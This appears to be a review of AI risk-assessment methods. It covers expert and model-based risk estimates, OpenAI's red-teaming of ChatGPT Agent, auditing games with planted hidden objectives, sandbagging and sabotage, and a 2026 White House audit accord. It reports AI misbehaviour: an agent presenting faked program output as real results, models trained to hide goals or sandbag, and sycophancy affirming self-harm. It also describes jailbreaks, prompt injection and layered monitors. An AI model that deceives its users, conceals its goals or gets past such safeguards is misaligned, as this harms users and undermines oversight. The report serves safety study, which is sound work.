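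The nine experts followed a variant of Delphi called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. They then discussed the answers in a workshop and estimated again. One kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, could require 50 such answers from each expert in each round. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

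### Language models as substitute experts

For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They instructed it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. For ransomware, where they had answers from both the panel and the model, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

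Such differences grow when the factors are multiplied. If a substitute panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success are each half as high, its estimate of the total risk is an eighth as high. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The model also sometimes estimated a lower risk from a more capable AI, although by the terms of the question that AI could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

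Lorenz and Fritz found stronger evidence in favour of substitutes. They asked panels of language models to predict how AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity tests, after showing them other agents' scores. The two leading models they tried were wrong by about five percentage points on average, while predicting the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the models lost most of this accuracy. The experiment shows that language models can use what they know about AI systems to predict test scores, but it did not test whether they can predict what criminals would achieve with those systems.

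Giving a model several expert roles also adds little variety. On the ransomware questions, one model's answers differed between roles by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. Answers from different models playing the same role still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. Five roles played by one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five independent ones, and the spread of their answers understates the uncertainty.

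The clearest advantage of using language models in place of a human panel is that researchers can easily question them again, whereas a human panel might need weeks to reconvene. When the models' estimates of ransom payments came out too low, Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning. Most had started from the average over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim refused to pay, instead of the average among victims who paid. After the researchers reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

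*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, raises two doubts about using language models to estimate risk. Repeating the estimates cannot resolve either one. First, nobody has established how accurate these estimates are, and agreement with human panels is weak evidence of accuracy because human panels disagree with each other. Second, the method is circular because developers would be relying on language models to judge the danger of language models. More capable models might also recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and bias their answers.

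### Whether judgement is unavoidable

Murray and colleagues defend the use of expert estimates, arguing that no data connect an AI system's score on a security test with the harm that would follow. Experiments cannot always fill this gap, because nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers attacking an espionage target or test an AI system that does not exist yet. Nuclear engineers rely on expert estimates for similar reasons.

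The argument for relying on expert judgement holds for some steps in a risk model, but for fewer than it seems to. Before Active Site's trial, forecasters could only estimate how much AI would help a novice in the laboratory. The trial then measured this for one set of models, and the median forecast for the AI group was five times too high. Jackson and colleagues describe expert elicitation as partly a way to compensate for weak evaluations, and they recommend trials to check individual parts of a risk model. Judgement is harder to replace where the answer depends on people's decisions, such as how many groups would attempt an attack or how quickly defenders would adapt. SaferAI's models leave out most of the defenders' response.

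A company that sets a capability threshold has already decided, usually without saying so, roughly how much harm it expects beyond that point. That judgement may be inaccurate, but refusing to give numbers would not remove it. Explicit estimates at least show where people disagree. SaferAI's two groups, for example, disagreed about whether skill at puzzles carries over to real attacks, a question researchers can investigate directly.

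The estimates are therefore more useful for making comparisons and choosing what to measure next than for deciding whether a risk is acceptably low. The same experts gave both the 1.25% and 0.4% figures for the influenza scenario. Their conclusion that safeguards would cut the risk by about two thirds would still hold if they overestimated both figures by the same factor, but not if they misjudged the safeguards, such as how well jailbreak protections resist a determined attacker. Red teams can test that resistance, whereas the panel had to assume the measures were in place.

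Even a perfectly calibrated panel would estimate only the risks it was asked about. Jackson and colleagues note that existing risk models may work as lower bounds, because each covers only a few chosen scenarios. A panel can assess a new danger once someone writes a question about it, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit entirely new kinds of attack, which nobody has yet described.

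Organisers can build a track record by asking the same people about events whose outcomes will soon be known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes one such question, about the cybercrime losses Americans report to the FBI. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

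An event can still come close to what a forecasting question describes without meeting its exact terms. The same survey asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

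## Red teams and subject experts: the testing of ChatGPT Agent

The testing of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, is one of the best-documented attempts to break safeguards against biological misuse. The system can browse the web, run code and use a person's online accounts. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it applied the safeguards it reserves for models with that ability.

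### How a red-team campaign works

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI plans a red-teaming campaign with outside testers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product, shows how the company applied this method.

1. **Choose the threat.** The developer's staff usually make the first choice, because they have seen the early test results. They ask what could go wrong, who would cause it and who would suffer. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI and outside biosecurity experts concluded that an attacker would need the system's help for weeks or months. They therefore looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden questions.
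2. **Recruit the testers.** The threat determines who is useful. OpenAI wanted people who understood misinformation and bias for its image generator DALL-E 3, and mostly biologists for ChatGPT Agent.
3. **Grant access.** The developer chooses which version the testers use, with or without safeguards. Early versions give the developer time to respond, but the findings may be out of date by the release.
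4. **Record the attempts.** Testers may explore freely or follow a set list of risks. For each finding they save the conversation and note the type of harm, its severity and their reasons for the rating.
5. **Grade the findings.** The developer decides whether each example breaks one of its policies, or whether it needs a new policy.
6. **Fix and retest.** The developer retrains the model, adjusts its filters or changes the product, and the testers try again. Staff can also turn the testers' prompts into an automated test for later models.

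Open-ended testing sometimes reveals a risk that nobody had listed. When red teamers talked to GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, it occasionally imitated the user's voice in its replies. OpenAI then built safeguards against this behaviour and a test for it.

### What the biology specialists found

OpenAI gave seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent, which lacked the released product's refusals. Each specialist spent three to five hours on potentially dangerous biological tasks and then filled out a survey. On average, they rated the system's success at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a specialist's level on questions about biology and laboratory methods, but was less reliable at operating other software.

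The specialists also had to judge how much the system would help people with less training, though they could not observe this. They expected graduate students and researchers from other fields to gain the most, because these people already have laboratory experience. A novice would still lack practical skills, and even a semi-experienced person could lose months of work and thousands of dollars because of some of the system's mistakes.

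Eight members of SecureBio tested the helpful-only version separately. They chose ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. During other tests, the system appeared to change. It gave answers after about 15 seconds instead of doing long research, and its scores fell below o3's. Outside testers of an unreleased product may therefore be measuring a temporary fault.

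SecureBio also noticed that when the system could not run a protein-design program, it wrote substitute code and presented the output as the real program's results. A person reading the output could see that the system had misled its user, whereas a score alone would have shown only that it had failed the task.

OpenAI then tested novices. Contractors trained in science or engineering, but not biology, took two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents. They could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT Agent for the other. On abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, the average was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

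These results are evidence against a large effect, which is all OpenAI designed the study to detect. The published margins of error do not rule out a smaller one. For abrin, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of three percentage points to a gain of 15.

The novices used a version with safeguards, so their quiz results do not contradict the specialists. Their scores barely changed, possibly because the safeguards worked, because the model lacked the necessary knowledge, or because the novices did not know what to ask. Giving the helpful-only version to another group of novices would have shown how much difference the safeguards made.

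### Attempts to get past the safeguards

To prevent biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, used automated monitors to check conversations, and banned users who tried to obtain forbidden information. Four outside groups looked for weaknesses in these protections or in the product's security.

| Group | What the testers could use | Published effort | Reported findings |
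|---|---|---|---|
| 16 recruited red teamers with biosafety-related PhDs | The product before release, with early safeguards | Not given | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation | Not given | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial weaknesses |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Prototypes, helpful-only models and confidential information | Four rounds of testing and repair | Seven universal jailbreaks, all since fixed |
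| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body | Early access, then the released product | Work during July 2025 | Two security flaws, with an attack that worked about half the time |

The 16 red teamers believed that 110 of their submissions showed unsafe behaviour. They sent the other 69 for OpenAI to look at, and in 25 of these the system had refused a harmless request. At least 94 of the 110 fell below OpenAI's threshold, which the company has not published. OpenAI either fixed the 16 cases above the threshold before release or judged the content acceptable. It did not report how many it fixed, so the number of confirmed weaknesses could be anything up to 16.

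The UK institute's work depended on unusually deep access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute's team could read the company's internal policy on biological misuse and the safety monitors' reasoning text. OpenAI also switched off account bans for the team, prepared special versions for it to test, and met with it about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports from May to August, but this total also covers GPT-5, so it cannot be compared directly with the seven jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent.

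Attackers do not have this access, so some of the institute's findings would have been much harder for them to make. Towards the end of the work, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have led OpenAI to ban an ordinary user. OpenAI also tested its enforcement by sending two days of the red teamers' activity through its normal review process. The process flagged every active tester, and staff banned their accounts.

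When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, it had fixed all seven jailbreaks and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing. The seven were found in earlier versions, so they are little evidence of how hard it would have been to find an eighth in the public version.

### A flaw found after release

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but tested its security after the release. It found two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

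Several cybersecurity organisations and OpenAI's own staff had already tested the agent before its release. They concentrated on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that the agent reads. OpenAI withheld details of their findings to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot tell whether these teams missed the flaws CAISI found or were looking for something else. OpenAI attributes CAISI's success to expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents. A team with only one of these skills might have overlooked the attack or dismissed the flaws as harmless.

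OpenAI also has not published how much the groups' findings overlapped, so nobody outside the company can use the overlap to estimate how many weaknesses all the groups missed.

### Adapting to the system

The main strength of a red team is its flexibility. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, gives an example from tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An upgraded version resisted attacks from earlier evaluations much better than its predecessor did, but when red teamers developed new attacks for it, the success rate rose dramatically. Repeating only the old attacks would have overstated how well the upgraded model could withstand a determined attacker.

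This flexibility makes results harder to compare, because two models may have faced attacks of different quality. Turning red teamers' prompts into a fixed test makes comparison easier. On a set of challenging prompts from the biology campaign, OpenAI found that the model's training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time, up from 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model. The fixed test will gradually lose value as developers train new models to resist those prompts.

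The combined protection depends heavily on the layers failing independently. In another test, the monitor that makes the final decision about biological content caught 83.8% of difficult dangerous cases. If its failures were unrelated to the model's, about 2% of dangerous requests would get past both (12.1% × 16.2%). But attackers look for methods that defeat both layers, so the real figure for a skilled attacker could be much higher. FAR.AI found ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way, but warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring.

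### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-team exercises, mostly by AI companies, and 104 research papers. They argued that treating red teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They objected to how companies and policymakers used the term. A 2023 US executive order, for example, mentioned red teaming eight times but did not specify which risks a red team should look for, who should take part or what should happen to the results.

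In some of the six exercises, paid crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two other exercises lasted six or seven months. Some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder problems unexplored. Detailed instructions steered people towards risks the organisers already had in mind, but vague ones could produce findings with little relevance to real use.

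None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model. Feffer and colleagues point out that employees may be reluctant to recommend stopping a release, and outside testers usually lack the power to stop one. All six exercises were still useful because they exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but they could not support a general claim that the models were safe.

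The charge only partly fits ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI published the threat it was testing for, the qualifications of many testers and several unfavourable findings, and it changed the product in response. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the company's precautionary approach, detailed reporting and use of outside red teams as a model for other developers. But OpenAI did not publish the cost of the campaigns or how long the 16 recruited red teamers worked. It also decided what counted as a serious finding and whether to release the product, which limited the testers' independence.

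OpenAI also had no published rule for when the testing was sufficient, and Ahmad and colleagues do not include one in their account of a campaign. OpenAI accepted that people might find new universal jailbreaks after the release, but considered the remaining risk low enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, it could ban attackers, and it had a bug bounty and a process for rapid repairs. A developer could instead commit in advance to testing until a team had worked a set number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This would make the decision to stop easier to check, although the result would still depend on the team's skill and access.

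Some harms are also unlikely to appear during a few hours of testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites OpenAI's reported failure in April 2025 to detect that GPT-4o had become excessively agreeable, which led the model to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. It also describes a study of posts in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussions of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before major news organisations reported on the problem. Tracking these posts over time provided an early warning that a short attempt to break a safeguard probably would not have.

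The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that risk management techniques are improving but remain insufficient. It describes methods for measuring the risks of general-purpose AI as still at an early stage, and finds especially little evidence about risks that arise when AI interacts with institutions such as banks, schools and hospitals. A red team that tests only the AI product will not see most of those interactions.

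Red teaming may also become harder as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues expect fewer people will know enough to judge whether a model's most advanced answers are dangerous. Reading harmful material can harm testers psychologically, and an undisclosed jailbreak is dangerous if it leaks.

### Automated and human attackers

Developers increasingly use software to generate and test attacks, which lets them try far more attacks than a human team could. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 AI security puzzles on an online platform. Players solved a puzzle 69.5% of the time when they used at least some automation on it, and 47.6% of the time when they worked entirely by hand.

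The players chose their own methods, so part of this difference may reflect their skill and persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged eight. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. This comparison is also skewed, because people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in a minute or two.

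OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a larger gap. The paper describes a language model that the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI recreated the scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red teamers in 13%.

The technical paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), also titled *GPT-Red*, shows that access to the target explains part of this advantage. GPT-Red could try an attack, study the response and revise the attack before submitting it. GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's special training, performed about as well as the human red teamers when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. It did much better when it could practise on the target, but still not as well as GPT-Red.

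OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the recreated competition, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, which suggests that its resistance was not limited to GPT-Red's attacks. But people wrote those attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so the result does not show how well it would resist people who could adapt their attacks to it. NIST's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that such adaptation could make a large difference.

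Wallace and colleagues also caution that their result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because humans may think of situations or types of attack that it missed. Gaikwad (2026) argues more broadly, in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, that comparisons between human and automated red teams usually measure how well each searches for harms that the organisers have already listed. On Gaikwad's account, an automated system can search for these harms more thoroughly but cannot identify an important harm that is missing from the list.

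GPT-Red is a partial counterexample, since an early version found a new class of attack, but OpenAI had set its goals. The result shows that automation can find new ways to cause a known harm. It is weaker evidence that automation can recognise a kind of harm its designers overlooked.

Gaikwad illustrates the problem with a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Gaikwad gave the model 75 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An automated judge found no unsafe answers in English but 35 among the 375 answers to the translations. No native speakers checked the answers, so errors by the translator or the judge may explain some of the difference. A test in English alone would have missed the possible problem however many attacks it included. Once Gaikwad had decided to include other languages, an ordinary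 computer could run the whole test in about two hours.

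## A technical audit with a known answer: finding a planted objective

The tests of ChatGPT Agent produced a list of weaknesses but no estimate of how many the testers had missed. An auditing game can provide such an estimate. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, other groups investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is, and the organisers score their answers. Many recent games follow the design of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. In that study, three of four teams found the flaw. Auditors have often done much worse in later games, especially when some of the models had no flaw.

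### Planting the objective

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models can have biases that people do not share. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models instead of doing what users wanted. They invented 52 biases for it to exploit, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish.

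In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training, which they repeated on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

1. The researchers trained the model on artificial documents describing the 52 biases.
2. They trained it to give answers that exploited most of the biases, but left five out.
3. They trained it to conceal the goal under questioning. One of the invented biases already gave it a reason to do so, because the documents stated that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

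The five omitted biases let the researchers check what the model had learned. A model that had only learned a set of habits would not be expected to act on these five, while one seeking high scores would exploit them too. The replica exploited them when the researchers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they only trained it to imitate high-scoring answers. Planting a goal is therefore harder than planting a habit, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told VentureBeat that the original project took several months.

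### Four teams and their access

The four teams had a few days to investigate the model. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send the model questions through an online interface, and it failed to find the goal despite extensive efforts.

Evidence came from the model's behaviour, its internal representations and its training data. The model had been trained to conceal its biases when replying as an assistant, but it sometimes mentioned them when researchers had it produce other kinds of text. This happened in 1.2% of samples with one technique and 11.4% with another. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can interpret, and found components related to the model's goal that were active even when it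 answered harmless questions. Auditors could also search the training data for traces of the biases.

The fourth team most likely failed because of its limited access, and the replication supports this. After training in concealment, the replica almost never mentioned the biases to an automated questioner, even when the researchers had told the questioner the secret. But only one team had limited access. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this team. The other three teams received both the weights and the data, so their success does not show which was more useful.

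People cannot play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with tools for chat, data analysis and examining the model's internals solved the original game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The tools for searching the training data and interpreting the model's internals mattered most. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

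### Success by tool and access level

A single planted goal cannot show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in four ways, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right, which is a generous standard.

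| What the agent could use | Access to internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations from an automated red-teaming tool | No | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of three tools in which a second AI model writes many varied prompts | No | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

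The best tools did not require access to the model's internals, and one tool that did require it made the agent less successful than chat alone. This does not necessarily contradict the Marks study, because none of the AuditBench tools let the agent search the training data. The agent also ignored some tools, followed false leads from others, and sometimes failed to interpret relevant evidence it saw.

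A better tool can change the result even when access stays the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a new version of the honesty tool on the half of the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The agent found 83% to 91% of the behaviours with the new version, 35% to 39% with the original and 42% to 44% with neither. But the best of the tools that did not use the models' internals had already reached 83% to 87% on the same models.

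The agent's success depended as much on how researchers had planted a behaviour as on which tools it used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger of two kinds of training to conceal it. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

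### Games that include clean models

The AuditBench models and the model in the Marks study all had a planted behaviour, so these games could measure misses but not false alarms. A false alarm occurs when an auditor reports a flaw in a model that has none.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game that measured both. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities during tests, a behaviour called sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but the organisers had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to mislead the auditors.

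In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine their internals, but not retrain them. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and one sandbagger, and concluded that the other sandbagger was the only model fit for release. A tool that examined the models' internals had indicated deception in that sandbagger, but the auditors did not trust the tool enough to rely on it. One of the harmless models they flagged was an ordinary small model to which the organisers had added layers that did nothing. It appeared larger than it was, so its weak performance looked suspicious.

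In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one of the harmless models, but no longer suspected the sandbagger they had caught earlier. They finished with two correct answers out of five. They had run out of time to try their best method on the tasks where the second sandbagger was underperforming.

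That method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question and see how much its score improved. It restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers, although the researchers found this out for one of them only after the game. It also raised one harmless model's score on a test by ten percentage points, so a large improvement does not prove that a model was hiding something. The method is better at revealing what a model can do than at showing whether it was sandbagging, but knowing what a model can do may be enough for a decision about safeguards. However, the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside testers often do not get the access needed to retrain a model.

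Auditors did much better when the flawed models did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an AI agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged conversations in which the other two committed sabotage, but these were lost when it summarised about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found them by reading the most suspicious conversations.

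A model can also cause a false alarm by making a false confession. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed a model with no planted behaviour to name its hidden goal. It sometimes invented one, such as keeping users engaged, and up to 9% of its answers matched one of the AuditBench behaviours.

### What a flag or a clearance is worth

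The value of an audit result depends on how common serious flaws are and how often the auditor is wrong. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious flaw, and an audit flags 75% of flawed models and 10% of clean ones. Out of 2,000 models, 100 would be flawed and 1,900 clean.

- The audit flags 75 flawed models and 190 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model is flawed is 75 out of 265, or about 28%.
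- It clears 25 flawed models and 1,710 clean ones. The chance that a cleared model is flawed is 25 out of 1,735, or about 1.4%.

Most flags are therefore false alarms, even though the audit correctly clears nine in ten clean models. A flag still raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 28%, which would justify a closer investigation but would be weak grounds for accusing a developer of releasing a dangerous model. The share of flags that are false alarms changes greatly when flaws are more or less common.

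| Share of models with a serious flaw | Chance that a flagged model is flawed | Chance that a cleared model is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 88% | 22% |
| 1 in 20 | 28% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 0.3% |

Organisers of auditing games often plant flaws in about half the models, as in the first row. An auditor whose flags are nearly always right in such a game could still raise mostly false flags in practice.

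A second audit of the flagged models would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first audit's, it would flag 56 of the 75 flawed models and 19 of the 190 clean ones, so about 75% of the models flagged twice would be flawed. But if only models flagged twice counted as flawed, the audits would miss 44 of the original 100 flawed models. The audits' mistakes also may not be independent, since a strange but harmless habit could mislead both auditors.

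Measured error rates can be much worse than those in the example. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, tested auditors on records of research instead of on models. One researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors, with AI help and 90 minutes per record, tried to identify the sabotaged ones. At one cut-off for suspicion, they flagged 51% of the sabotaged records and 31% of the honest ones. If one record in 20 were sabotaged, a flag from these auditors would raise the chance that a record was sabotaged only from 5% to 8%, and not being flagged would lower it to 3.6%.

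Some AI auditors seem to have done better than the human auditors. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the individual acts of sabotage, compared with 17% for the humans, but there were too few experiments to be sure of the difference.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

In real audits, there is rarely a known list of flaws to check the findings against, so error rates for audits come mainly from auditing games, where the flaws are planted. Those rates apply to real audits only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones.

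Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers usually add them through brief training on a narrow subject, which can leave obvious traces inside the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Tools that examine a model's internals still varied widely in how well they found the quirks. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a stage of the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would develop.

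Planting a flaw can also damage the model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in models that answered medical questions. Depending on the bias, an AI auditor found it either more or less easily in models that had kept more of their original ability. All three tools for examining the models' internals helped the auditor find racial bias, but one made it worse at finding age bias.

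Other planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. The UK institute's organisers trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so these models could do so without reasoning about it. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which the institute's models could not do.

The known answer in these audits can be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. An auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) considers it unclear whether a tool's benefits in these auditing games carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

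The games also make an auditor's job simpler. In the Marks study and AuditBench, success meant finding one particular thing. A real model may have several serious flaws, and finding one does not mean the search is over. One of Shenoy and colleagues' sabotaged records contained three acts of sabotage. Four of the five auditors who examined it fully identified one serious act, but none of them found the other two. Across the whole study, the auditors' combined reports missed 16 of the 33 acts entirely.

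Anthropic has used the same methods on models it planned to release. One of its agents found seven of ten planted behaviours in test models. The agent also helped audit Claude 4 and found several unexpected behaviours that the company described in its safety report. Nobody knows whether it found 70% of Claude 4's unexpected behaviours or far fewer. The games test whether auditors can find a flaw, but not whether an auditor hired by the developer would report it.

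## Audits as an institution: the White House accord of 2026

An auditor's findings are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them, and the developer that hired the auditor may prefer to keep them quiet. On 29 September 2026, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six AI companies promised the US government that they would hire outside auditors who report to an independent committee of each company's board. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord is about a page long and lets the companies set most of the terms of the auditors' work.

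### What the companies agreed to do

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable models.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
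2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

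The board committee lets warnings bypass the executives who want to release a model. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start".

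It also contained no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
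| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring basic internal standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The companies must therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they have standards for the auditors to check. Starting early would let auditors advise on the standards and perhaps improve them, but auditors who help write a standard may later be judging their own work. The board committee could also meet before an auditor has tested anything, because the companies have not agreed on a deadline for the audits.

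### What the accord leaves open

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, and would profit from rules that favour accredited firms. But the gap is real, as anyone can check in the published commitments.

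The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord's third layer, the auditor assesses the company's controls. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), describes the task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which would require studying the models themselves. In its December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which suggests continuing work rather than a single report.

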